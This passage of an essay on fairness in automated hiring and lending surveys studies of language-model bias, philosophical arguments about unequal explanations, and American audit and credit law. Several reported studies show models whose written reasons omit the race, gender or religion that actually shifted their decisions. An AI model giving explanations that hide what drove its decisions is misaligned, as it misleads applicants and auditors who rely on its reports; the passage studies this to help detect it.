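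They turned this comparison into a measure. For each piece of information in a question, they estimate how much the model's answers change when they alter or remove it, and how often the model's explanations cite it. Faithfulness is the correlation between the two. In one question, a rich man and a low-income man are helping at a bake sale, and the model has to say which is generally incompetent. For GPT-4o, the men's wealth had a large effect on the answers (0.64) but never appeared in the explanations, while the tasks they were doing had almost no effect (0.03) but appeared every time. The correlation was −0.34, but this estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only three pieces of information.

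GPT-4o almost always declined to choose between the men and said the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the information about wealth, it frequently picked the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth seems to have made the model more cautious, but its explanations left this out. When the researchers instead swapped the men's wealth, GPT-4o became more likely to pick the man asking for help, who was now the rich one. The explanations hid this bias too, which was not the stereotyped one. An omission can therefore conceal a safety measure, a prejudice or both, so an auditor has to look at the decisions as well.

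Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, examined both the decisions and the explanations of models screening résumés that differed only in signals of race or gender. With simple prompts and an instruction not to discriminate, the models showed little bias. Adding realistic details, such as a description of the employer's culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, produced gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates. Keyword searches and a review by GPT-4o found no explanation that mentioned race or gender. The same was true of Claude 4 Sonnet's explanations for the 63 résumés where changing the demographic signal changed the decision.

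Veldanda set out to find the reverse case, in which decisions are biased but the written reasons look neutral. A search for mentions of race can't establish justification parity, because the explanations might still have differed in length or respect, which nobody measured.

### When neutral wording hides a moving standard

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for such omissions. They used one language model to propose attributes that might matter, such as gender or fluency in Spanish, and to write two versions of each application, with and without the attribute. They then compared another model's decisions on the two. They counted an attribute as a hidden bias if it significantly shifted the decisions but the model cited it in its reasoning in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed. They tested seven models on 1,336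 job applications, 2,500 loan applications and 1,500 university applications.

On the loan applications, Claude Sonnet 4 approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than otherwise identical members of the majority religion. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair, the two explanations sound reasonable when read separately, but the rejection described the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as insurmountable, while the approval described the same ratio as outweighed by the applicant's creditworthiness.

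Justification parity misses this fault because it compares the reasons given for the same decision, and these two versions received different decisions. An auditor who compared refusals only with other refusals could find them equally detailed and polite even if the model held applicants of different religions to different standards.

Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one attribute related to race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In admissions it sometimes counted an applicant's background as a benefit to diversity, and in lending it noted the background and called it irrelevant. The admissions mentions are useful to an auditor because they give a reason that may be affecting decisions, while the lending mentions are less useful because a biased model could also call the background irrelevant.

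The figures depend on another language model's judgement of whether an explanation cites an attribute. On 100 examples, that model agreed with human annotators 84% of the time. It mostly erred by reporting citations that the humans did not see, so the method probably misses some hidden biases. Arcuschin and colleagues also treat a dismissal such as "not a factor" as a citation, so a model could avoid detection by routinely denying that race matters.

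Keita and colleagues come closest to showing equal justifications alongside unequal outcomes. They asked models to estimate a salary for each résumé and, in a separate request, to write a short recommendation. In one experiment, they changed only the name, title and pronouns on 300 résumés. When they told DeepSeek to act as an ordinary recruiter, the male version raised its salary estimate by 1.47%, or $1,208, but the proportions of adjectives suggesting warmth and assertiveness in the recommendations hardly changed. Across four models and two recruiter roles, changing these details had a significant effect in four of eight salary comparisons but only one of sixteen adjective comparisons.

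The recommendations do differ when the résumés describe men and women differently. In their main study, Keita and colleagues described male candidates with words like "decisive" and female candidates with words like "empathetic", and the models wrote warmer recommendations for the women. Most of this difference disappeared when the researchers ignored adjectives that appeared in only one version of the résumé, so the models were largely repeating what they had read. An auditor who changes both the name and the description therefore cannot tell whether a difference in the recommendations comes from bias in the model or from an accurate summary of the résumé.

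These results still fall short of the case we want. The models wrote the recommendations without seeing their own salary estimates, so the texts do not explain the salaries. Adjectives are also a poor measure of how complete and clear the reasons are.

### Models released in 2026

The studies that examine decisions and written reasoning together mostly used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models can make quite different decisions. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models on more than 24,000 pairs of job applications that differed only in whether the name was typically Black or typically white. GPT-3.5, from 2023, favoured white candidates by 2.1 percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender, while GLM-5.1 favoured Black candidates by 1.6 points. The models had to answer with a single word, so the study did not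 test their explanations.

Asking for an explanation might also have changed those decisions. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026) had 18 models screen anonymised résumés that still contained clues to ethnicity and gender, such as languages and hobbies. When the models had to write two or three sentences before deciding, the average gap in success between the best- and worst-treated groups rose from 6.5 to 7.2 percentage points in one setting and from 6.3 to 7.2 in another. Some models improved and others got worse, with no significant overall direction. Karvonen and Marks found a larger effect in the opposite direction: racial gaps of 6 to 9 points with one-word answers disappeared when the models reasoned first, but returned when the prompt also required high selectivity. Evidence that one-word decisions are fair therefore doesn't show that decisions are fair when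 a model must also explain them.

### A test that could settle the question

A better experiment would let the model make the decision. Researchers would give it each application in three separate prompts. They would ask only for a decision in the first, ask for a decision with reasons in the second, and, as Veldanda did, state the decision and ask for reasons in the third. Comparing the first two would show whether asking for reasons changes the decision. The last two would show whether the model explains decisions it was given the same way it explains its own.

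The researchers would send every prompt many times, at the temperature the employer or lender actually uses, and swap names both within groups and between them. For a measure $m$ such as length, let $X$ and $X'$ be letters to people with different names from one group, and $Y$ and $Y'$ letters to people with different names from the other. The quantity to test is

$$\text{excess} = E|m(X)-m(Y)| - \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(E|m(X)-m(X')| + E|m(Y)-m(Y')|\bigr)$$

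The excess is zero when the measure has the same distribution in both groups. If letters differ by an average of 30 words between groups and 28 within each group, the excess is 2 words. If the lengths follow bell curves with the same spread, even this small excess means that the groups' average lengths differ by about 13 words. The researchers should therefore report the signed difference too.

Testing decisions for bias requires a much larger sample than Veldanda's 80 templates. Suppose changing the applicant's group changes the decision on 10% of applications, with a net advantage of 3 percentage points for one group. A study would need about 860 pairs of applications to have an 80% chance of detecting that advantage. The sample should also cover more than race and gender. In *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) found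 that models given the usual training to follow instructions selected women 13% more often than otherwise identical men and Black candidates 8% more often than otherwise identical white candidates, but selected disabled candidates 6% less often than otherwise identical candidates without a disability.

If a model favours women, the women it rejects will have weaker applications on average than the men it rejects, so their letters may rightly list more shortcomings. Researchers comparing letters for the same decision can avoid this problem by using only applications that the model nearly always rejects, or nearly always accepts, under both names. For the remaining applications, they can check whether the model cites the factor that changed the decision, as Matton and colleagues and Arcuschin and colleagues do.

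People would then have to read the letters. Raters who do not know the applicant's group could judge how complete, clear and respectful each letter is, and whether it tells the applicant what to do next. Several raters should read each letter, because Arcuschin and colleagues' two annotators did not always agree even on the simpler question of whether a text cites a particular reason. Only readers can judge whether the 17 extra words women received in Veldanda's study were useful advice or padding.

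## Whether unequal explanations are a wrong of their own

Suppose a bank's decisions pass every outcome test, but it gives the women it refuses a single line of explanation and the men it refuses a page of advice. If this difference wrongs the women, an audit of the bank's decisions will miss that wrong. Otherwise, unequal explanations matter only as a clue to some other problem.

The argument for a separate criterion has three steps:

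1. Decision-makers owe people consistent standards and usable reasons, as well as fair results.
2. A model can fail to provide consistent standards or usable reasons even though its results are fair.
3. So fair results do not settle whether the decision-maker treated people fairly.

Earlier examples support the second step. For example, the bank that scores men on income and women on education satisfies every group criterion while applying two standards. The dispute is mostly about the first step, which combines a claim about standards with a claim about reasons. These two claims need separate support.

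### Consistent standards

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls distinguishes three ways in which a procedure can relate to a fair result. We know what a fair division of a cake is, and having the person who cuts it take the last piece produces that division. In a criminal trial, we also know what counts as the right result, but no procedure guarantees it. A fair lottery has no right result apart from the procedure, so the result is fair whoever wins, because the draw was fair.

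Lending is mostly like a trial because there is a fact about who will repay, so it makes sense to judge a lender partly by its results. But no model can predict perfectly who will repay. Suppose 200 applicants have the same predicted risk and the bank has money for 100 loans. There is no correct set of 100 to choose, so the result can be fair only if the bank chooses fairly. Equal approval rates for men and women would not make the result fair if the bank chose the men by lot and the women by income.

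Rawls also thinks that consistency has some value even when the rules are unjust, because people then know what the rules require and can protect themselves. But he adds that treating similar cases similarly does not guarantee justice. Germino and colleagues cite Rawls for the view that justice requires both fair outcomes and procedures that treat similar people similarly. This reading is reasonable, but it doesn't settle which people count as similar, and most of the objections below depend on that question.

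### Usable reasons

*The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021) starts from Kafka's novel *The Trial*, whose hero can neither obey the rules nor contest his arrest because nobody tells him what the rules are. Vredenburgh argues that people have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to have a say in the rules, adjust their behaviour to meet them, and hold decision-makers to account for mistakes. This interest supports a right to explanation from institutions that people cannot avoid, or that distribute goods too important to forgo. The right holds only if explanations protect the interest better than the alternatives do, and without imposing too great a burden.

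One alternative is to give people evidence without reasons. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, whom several employers rejected for low-skill jobs after personality tests. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result, and his father, a retired lawyer, used this to file a discrimination complaint. Most applicants don't have a lawyer in the family, and to contest a rejection they would need to know why the employer considers the test relevant to the job.

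The right Vredenburgh proposes covers a high-level description of the rule, the main reasons for it, general information about what causes good outcomes, and free expert help in using this information. It does not extend to a personal list of attributions. The Australian government, for example, looked for welfare debts by spreading each person's yearly income evenly over the year, so seasonal workers appeared to have earned money in weeks when they had earned none. Once campaigners publicised the method, people could correct mistaken debt notices without knowing exactly how the system had processed their own case.

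Vredenburgh argues that when an institution distributes scarce benefits, fair competition requires people to be equally well placed, but doesn't require everyone to reach a fixed level of understanding. If rejected men learn how to improve their applications and rejected women don't, the next round of hiring will be unfair even if this round was fair. When an institution hands out punishments or withholds entitlements, equality is not enough, because everyone needs to understand the rules well enough to follow them. Giving everyone equally useless explanations would therefore still violate the right to an explanation.

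This is good support for caring about the accuracy of explanations, the route to approval and the content of letters. It gives less support to attribution parity. The bank that scores men on income and women on education could publish both rules, and every applicant would know what to do. Our complaint against that bank is inconsistency, and we have to rely on Rawls to support that complaint. In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar makes the related argument that people must be able to know how those who govern them use their power, and to challenge it. Publishing both rules would help to meet that requirement too.

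### How people judge outcomes and procedures

The third source of support is psychological. Thibaut and Walker found that people in legal disputes would give up control over the decision as long as they kept control over presenting their case. *Justice at the Millennium* (Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues, 2001) combined 183 later studies of fairness in organisations. The table shows how strongly people's ratings of outcome fairness correlated with their other ratings. The last column adjusts for the unreliability of the questionnaires.

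| What people rated | Correlation with outcome fairness | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the procedure | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| Control over presenting their case | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Consistency, accuracy, lack of bias and similar criteria | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Politeness and respect | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Explanations | 0.39 | 0.46 |
| Procedure in the broadest sense, all measures combined | 0.56 | 0.67 |

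A correlation of 0.57 means that ratings of outcomes account for about a third of the variation in ratings of procedures. The four more specific ratings account for another 24%. So the two judgments are related but distinct. The correlation varies considerably between studies, and two that Colquitt and colleagues cite found unadjusted correlations of 0.72 and 0.74. It was also higher when researchers combined several aspects of procedure in one scale (0.63, or 0.77 adjusted). *The Role of Justice in Organizations* (2001), a separate analysis of 190 samples with 64,757 participants, also concluded that the distinction between kinds of justice is worth making.

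These figures are evidence that people apply more than one standard, but not that they are right to. Colquitt and colleagues follow their field's convention of calling an act just if most people perceive it as just. That works for predicting how employees will behave, but a majority can approve of a discriminatory rule. The correlations therefore make the first step of the argument more plausible without proving it. They also show a gap in the four meanings of explanation fairness. Control over presenting one's case was the rating least correlated with outcomes, but none of the four meanings includes a chance for an applicant to speak.

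### Do explanations matter only through their effects?

A critic could say that applicants want the loan, not the explanation. If two people get the same decision and neither acts on the explanation, it is hard to say what either has lost. If someone wastes a year on bad advice or misses the chance to appeal, that loss is itself an outcome. Vredenburgh's argument fits this view well, since it bases the value of explanations on what people can do with them.

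In *No right to an explanation*, Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue that people have no right to most kinds of explanation in most cases. According to a summary by MINT Research, a group with which both are affiliated, they consider a general right often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted. Even if they are correct, giving people unequal explanations could still be wrong. For example, employees have no right to free lunches at work, but an employer who provides them only for men wrongs the women.

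The critic and the defender disagree less about attributions than it seems. As we saw with EDiff, if the population-wide Shapley values of a decision differ between a man and a woman who are otherwise identical, then some possible applicant's approval depends on sex, even if no such person has applied yet. Someone who cares only about outcomes can still object to a model whose results are fair only because of who happened to apply.

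The attributions of a score, by contrast, can differ even when no decision would. The toy bank's six extra points for men make no difference to anyone if its cut-off for men is also six points higher. I think the critic is right about this case, because nobody has been deprived of anything, even though the explanation of the score is odd.

Refusal letters are the hardest case for the critic. A bank might refuse loans to a man and a woman who will never apply for one again, and send him a page of reasons but her only a line. The difference has no further effect on either of them, but she still seems to have a complaint, because the bank treated him as someone who deserved an answer and did not treat her that way. The critic can reply that respect is a good, which the bank has distributed unequally. But then the letters count as outcomes that a comparison of approval rates leaves out, so an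 auditor has to read them on either view.

### People, coins and rooms

So far we have assumed that outcome criteria are sound. Hedden (2021) argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that most of them are not requirements of fairness. In Hedden's example, each person gets a random coin labelled with its chance of landing heads, and is then randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm reads each label and predicts heads if the chance is above 0.5. It ignores the rooms, and no other algorithm could be expected to do as well. For simplicity, suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels suggest.

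| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Actual heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False-negative rate | 10% | 40% |

Demographic parity and equalised odds fail, even though the base rates are equal. Of the eleven criteria Hedden considers, only calibration holds. Since the algorithm is obviously fair to the people in both rooms, Hedden concludes that the other ten cannot be necessary for fairness, though a violation may still be evidence that something is wrong.

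The example works just as well against explanation criteria if a prediction of heads counts as an approval. The average label is 0.5, so the label's attribution is +0.25 or −0.375 in room A and +0.1 or −0.1 in room B, which violates Equal Treatment. Refused people are 0.375 short of the cut-off in room A and only 0.1 short in room B, which violates recourse parity. If the algorithm's explanations round each label to one decimal place, they are exact for everyone in room B and wrong for everyone in room A, which violates explanation quality parity. Yet nobody is worse off because of their room, since a coin labelled 0.75, for example, would get the same prediction and explanation in either.

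The remaining comparison is between people who are alike except for their group. Hedden allows that fairness may also constrain an algorithm's inner workings, for example by requiring it to ignore the protected attribute and its proxies. Such a requirement is closer to matched attribution parity than to any test of outcomes.

The obvious reply is that predictions about people differ from predictions about coins. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a paper by Viganò and colleagues, who argue that morally distinct types of predictions need different fairness constraints. The cases do differ, since a coin's label gives that coin's own chance of landing heads, while a bank estimates an applicant's risk from how other people have behaved. Race and sex also affect people's incomes, whereas the rooms have no effect on the coins. Hedden concedes that the example is unrealistic but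 points out that one counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary.

I find that convincing, but auditors rarely need a criterion that holds in every conceivable case. They need evidence about actual lenders, and Hedden accepts that group differences can provide it. Calibration may not be necessary for fairness either. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, Lippert-Rasmussen argues that we do not ordinarily think a lack of calibration in hiring entails unfair bias.

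### Treating similar people differently to equalise results

The experiments showed that training a model for demographic parity can lead it to favour the disadvantaged group. On the compensation view, this may be what fairness requires. If discrimination has held down women's pay, a woman and a man with the same income are not in the same position, and giving her extra points corrects for a misleading income figure.

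In *Fairness Through Awareness*, Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012) propose that a model should treat people similarly to the extent that they are similar for the task at hand. They recognise that this can conflict with demographic parity when groups differ a lot. For such cases they describe a form of affirmative action that relaxes the rule between groups but keeps it within each group.

*Does Mitigating ML's Impact Disparity Require Treatment Disparity?* (Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley, 2018) shows that a model tends to rely on proxies if it has to produce similar results for two groups but cannot use group membership when it makes decisions. In the paper's simulated hiring data, which included work experience and hair length, the model rewarded long hair, which helped long-haired men and hurt short-haired women. Openly using a different cut-off for each group avoids this problem because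 it preserves the ranking within each group.

Compensation can also improve one kind of explanation fairness while worsening another. In the small case from the experiments, income averages 0.5 in group A and −0.5 in group B, and the bank approves half of all applicants. Without a bonus, the average refused applicant falls short of the cut-off by 0.64 units of income in group A and 1.01 in group B. With the two-point bonus that achieves demographic parity, the average shortfall is 0.80 in both groups. So the bonus produces recourse parity but violates matched attribution parity, and a bank that uses this rule cannot satisfy both.

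Germino and colleagues accept that correcting for social bias requires treating groups somewhat differently, but they say it should not mean treating similar people differently. The small case shows that this is sometimes unavoidable. Their argument about incentives is better. If a model counts debt more heavily against women and gives them more credit for education, women have a reason to avoid debt and stay in education even if it lowers their income. The model could then reinforce the inequality it was compensating for.

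A flat bonus does not create this incentive, because an extra £1,000 still adds the same number of points to everyone's score. An auditor could accept compensation in principle but require every other input to count the same for everyone. The whole adjustment would then appear in the attribution of the protected attribute, where people can see and debate it. To check this, the auditor would need EDiff for each input separately, not only the total.

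Hedden's argument weakens the case for compensating for an unfair society inside the model. If unequal results do not make an algorithm unfair, the remedy may lie elsewhere, and Hedden mentions reparations and tax reform as well as different cut-offs for different groups. But a bank can change its cut-offs right away, without waiting for others to reform taxes.

### When the same fact means different things

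The relevance objection is that identical reasons can be unfair because the same fact may be evidence of different things in different groups. Suppose losing a job raises an applicant's chance of default by 20 percentage points, while taking parental leave doesn't change it. A bank records only whether an applicant has a gap in employment. Among men with a gap, 90% lost a job and 10% took leave, while among women, 25% lost a job and 75% took leave. If equal numbers of men and women have gaps, the best single adjustment is 11.5 points. The table gives the added risk under three rules.

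| Rule | Woman, lost job | Woman, leave | Man, lost job | Man, leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One adjustment for everyone | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 11.5 |
| One adjustment for each sex | 5 | 5 | 18 | 18 |
| Record the reason for the gap | 20 | 0 | 20 | 0 |

The first rule satisfies matched attribution parity but overstates women's added risk by 6.5 points on average. The second rule is right on average for each sex but treats a father who took leave almost like someone who lost a job.

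According to lecture notes from the University of Toronto, women reoffend less often than men with the same COMPAS score, so a score that ignores sex overstates women's risk. Sharad Goel, in an abstract for a talk announced in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, warns that forbidding a model to use protected attributes can harm the groups the ban was meant to protect. Dwork and colleagues imagine one group in which the most talented students go into engineering and the less talented into finance, and a second group in which the reverse is true. An employer who looks for finance graduates in both groups hires the less talented students from the first.

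The best reply is that once the bank records why someone was out of work, as in the last row of the table, a single rule is accurate for all four people, and men and women get the same reasons. Hedden also recommends looking for more information when calibration conflicts with ignoring group membership, but accepts that there may be none. Suppose the coins have no labels and we know only that those in room A land heads 10% of the time and those in room B 30%. A calibrated prediction then has to use the room. Hedden would rather give up the rule against using group membership than calibration. So matched attribution parity is a reasonable demand only when the inputs include what matters for the decision.

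### How each meaning fares

The table shows how each objection affects each meaning. An objection defeats a criterion if it shows that a fair model can violate that criterion, and weakens a criterion if it shows that an added condition is needed.

| | Only effects matter | Coins and rooms | Compensation | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attribution parity, whole groups** | Weakened | Defeated | Defeated | Defeated |
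| **Attribution parity, matched people** | Weakened | Stands | Weakened | Weakened |
| **Explanation quality parity** | Weakened | Weakened | Stands | Stands |
| **Recourse parity** | Stands | Weakened | Stands | Stands |
| **Justification parity** | Stands | Weakened | Stands | Stands |

Every "weakened" entry in the second column depends on the auditor comparing similar people rather than whole groups. Explanation quality parity also depends on somebody using the explanations. It survives the compensation and relevance objections because a bank that gives one group a bonus, or reads a career gap differently for men and women, can describe its rule accurately to everyone. Justification parity survives them for a similar reason, since two letters can be equally full and respectful while giving different reasons. Recourse parity survives the relevance objection only if we measure recourse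 by the effort it takes rather than by distance.

The moral case for treating unequal explanations as a wrong of their own is strongest for letters and routes to approval, which researchers have found harder to measure. It is weakest for attribution parity, even though that has the most mathematical work behind it.

### Whether people notice unfair models

An auditor might hope to avoid these arguments by asking people whether a model's explanations seem fair. In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) tested how well such judgments match real disparities. They trained one logistic regression on COMPAS records to predict reoffending, with race as an input, and a second on data processed to remove racial bias, which changed the weight on race from 0.177 to −0.036. They then asked 160 online workers in the United States to rate, from 1 to 7, how fair the software's predictions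 about six defendants were. For two of the six, changing the defendant's race would have changed the original model's prediction.

Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation. The two global kinds gave either the weight of every input or the reoffending rate for every category of person in the data. The two local kinds showed either which changes to the defendant's details would have reversed the prediction or what happened to people with the same characteristics.

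People rated the corrected model as fairer than the original, and they gave lower ratings to predictions that depended on race. Local explanations made the second difference clearer. But all the defendants whose prediction depended on race were very close to the cut-off, where the original model was only about 52% confident. Some participants may have rated these predictions lower because they looked like guesses.

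Participants' existing beliefs also affected their ratings. Even an explanation stating that the prediction would have been different if the defendant had been white lowered fairness ratings only among people who already thought it unfair to use race. The third of participants who considered using race fair or were neutral did not rate the original model as less fair than the corrected one. The details are uncertain because only 20 people saw each combination of model and explanation, but an auditor should be wary of using such ratings as a test, since the result would depend on whom the auditor asked.

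A misleading explanation can also make people misjudge a model. *On the Relationship Between Explanations, Fairness Perceptions, and Decisions* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, 2022) reviews experiments by Lakkaraju and Bastani in which models used race or gender, but their explanations cited legitimate inputs correlated with race or gender instead. The explanations closely matched the models' behaviour and led people to trust models they should not have trusted.

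Schoeffer and colleagues suspect that such mistakes carry over into decisions. If an explanation makes a model seem fairer than it is, people may follow the model's advice when they should override it. The studies they review do not settle this, because each covers only part of the path from explanations to perceptions to decisions. In one, the only effect of explanations was to make people rely on the model too much. In another, workers who screened reports of child maltreatment were less likely to follow the model's advice when it was wrong.

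Schoeffer and colleagues' later experiment, *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2024), tested how explanations affect both how fair people think a model is and how much they rely on it. Participants predicted occupations from short biographies with a model's help. When the explanations highlighted words associated with gender, participants thought the model less fair and overrode it more often. But the explanations did not help them tell its correct recommendations from its incorrect ones. When the highlighted words seemed relevant to the job, participants tended to accept the model's stereotyped mistakes.

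Wang and colleagues cite evidence that people are more willing to support an unfair outcome when they feel the process was fair, which is a reason not to treat satisfaction with an explanation as a sign of fairness. For example, a bank that sends everyone a full and courteous letter may receive fewer complaints about decisions that people ought to contest.

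## What current law requires auditors to check

Most auditors work for an employer or lender that must comply with a particular law, and that law affects what they check more than the moral case for equal explanations does. New York City's Local Law 144 requires an audit of outcomes. American discrimination law covers how a decision-maker treated people and, in some areas, outcomes as well. American credit law and European data-protection law require reasons for decisions.

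### New York City's bias audit

Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, comes close to requiring a predictions-only audit. It covers automated tools that score or screen people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has examined it within the past year and a summary of the results is public. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines the central figure, the *impact ratio*:

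$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{selection rate of the group}}{\text{selection rate of the most selected group}}$$

If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, the women's impact ratio is 0.30/0.40 = 0.75. This ratio measures demographic parity, and the auditor calculates it by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

Under the *four-fifths guideline*, federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, calls the guideline "merely a rule of thumb". Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. In the city's worked example of a tool that scores "culture fit", Asian women have a ratio of 0.33. The employer has to publish that figure, but the local law doesn't stop it from using the tool.

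For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, but the 20 highest scorers are all men. The impact ratio is 1.00, yet an employer that interviews the top 20 will interview no women.

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) reviewed all 116 audits they could find from the law's first sixteen months and found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53% of them. Some audits used invented data, and in at least one, the auditor produced applicants' scores with a random-number generator. Random scores cannot show how a tool treats anyone, although the rule does allow test data when an employer has too little real data.

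Missing data were a more common problem, since 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. In the city's own example, a tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, a ratio of 0.84, but the calculation leaves out 250 people whose race or sex is unknown. If all 250 were Black, the ratio would be 0.51 if the tool had rejected them all and 1.27 if it had selected them all. Those extremes are unlikely, but when Gerchick and colleagues did the same calculation for the published audits, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That share was 28% when they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

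Employers also have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covers them. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that weighs a tool's score equally with an interview can therefore skip the audit. *Null Compliance* (2024) is named after the resulting uncertainty. When an employer posts no audit, outsiders can't tell whether it has broken the law or isn't covered by it.

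The state comptroller criticised the city's enforcement in December 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline did not reach the responsible department. The department has since agreed to most of the recommended changes.

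The employer must tell candidates in advance that it will use a tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool assesses. It doesn't have to tell rejected candidates why the tool scored them as it did.

### Treatment and impact in American law

*Disparate treatment* means treating someone differently because of a protected attribute. *Disparate impact* means applying a neutral rule that disproportionately disadvantages one group without a legitimate justification. The Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), where the employer required diplomas and test scores it had not shown to be relevant to the jobs.

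The toy bank's six extra points for men would be disparate treatment. Scoring men on income and women on education would also be disparate treatment, even though the bank that does this has an impact ratio of exactly 1. The bank that lends on income alone approves 31% of women and 69% of men, a ratio of 0.45, but it applies one rule to everyone, so a claim against it would have to be about disparate impact. The bank could answer that income predicts repayment, and the claimant could reply that another rule would predict repayment just as well with a smaller gap.

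The federal government has largely turned against disparate-impact claims. Executive Order 14281, of April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". Workers can still sue, because a president cannot repeal a statute, and Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main employment statute, has expressly provided for these claims since 1991. But in September 2025 the EEOC told its staff to close complaints based only on disparate impact, so workers must now bring those cases without its help.

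The change in credit law went further. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination by lenders, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes most of the rules under it, known as Regulation B. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removes the "effects test" from those rules and states that the Act does not provide for it. The CFPB reasons that the Act, unlike Title VII, does not refer to the effects of a lender's actions. It also fears that lenders worried about impact claims will take race and sex into account to avoid them. Opponents replied that Congress had endorsed the effects test in committee reports, and that impact claims matter more as lenders adopt artificial intelligence. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the change.

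Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) gives the effective date as 21 July 2026 and notes that the CFPB had never taken this position before. Mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act because the Supreme Court allowed them in 2015.

The new rule still bans neutral criteria that stand in for a protected attribute, but only if the lender designed or applied them intending to help or harm people because of that attribute. This intent requirement is a poor fit for machine learning. A lender that chooses postcodes to exclude Black applicants breaks the rule, but the rule as written doesn't seem to apply if a neural network learns to use postcodes in the same way without anyone intending it. The refused applicants are no better off in the second case.

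The courts may not accept the CFPB's reading. On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers asked a federal court to overturn the changes (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*). Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts this as the second such case. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act allows impact claims.

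Several states have kept or added rules about discriminatory effects. Since 1 January 2026, Illinois has required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and has barred them from using it in a discriminatory way (Cunningham and Witt, 2026). The statute covers AI that "has the effect" of discriminating, so a worker doesn't have to prove intent. New Jersey adopted detailed disparate-impact rules in December 2025 that cover credit as well as employment. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student-loan company, over allegations that its underwriting model had a disparate impact and that its refusal notices gave inaccurate reasons. The case is unusual because it concerned both outcomes and explanations, but the attorney general did not allege that the notices were worse for one group.

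### Refusal notices in American credit law

A lender that refuses credit must send an *adverse action notice*, which either gives specific reasons or tells the applicant how to request them. In its official commentary, the CFPB says the lender must disclose the principal reasons but sets no fixed number. Under the rules quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, it isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, but the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is therefore an acceptable reason.

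This standard requires less than most of the explanations discussed so far provide, because the lender doesn't have to say how much each factor counted or what change would lead to approval. But the lender's reasons must accurately describe factors it considered, so a bank breaks the rule if it blames income for a refusal that was based on postcode.

Accurate notices can still give different reasons for the same refusal. The commentary allows a lender with a scoring system to compare the applicant either with all applicants or with those who only just passed, and to report the factors on which the applicant falls furthest short. Suppose the toy bank drops the six points for men. The woman with £45,000 and three years of education after sixteen still scores 57. She falls short on education compared with the average applicant, who has £35,000 and four years, but on income compared with people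 who just pass, who average £48,000 and three years.

| Compared with | Income | Education | Reason in the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 10 points above | 4 points below | Education |
| Applicants who just passed | 3 points below | Equal | Income |

Both notices would be lawful. The first reason matches her Shapley values, and the second matches one of her counterfactual explanations.

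A CFPB circular first released in 2023 said that a lender using AI could not pick reasons from the official sample form when none of them fitted (CFPB, 2024). An earlier circular said that lenders must give specific reasons even when their algorithms are hard to interpret, but the agency withdrew it on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). WBK's *Federal Regulatory Developments* lists several withdrawn items on AI and refusal notices. The duty to give specific reasons remains, because it comes from the Act and Regulation B, not the circulars.

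### Explanation rights in the European Union

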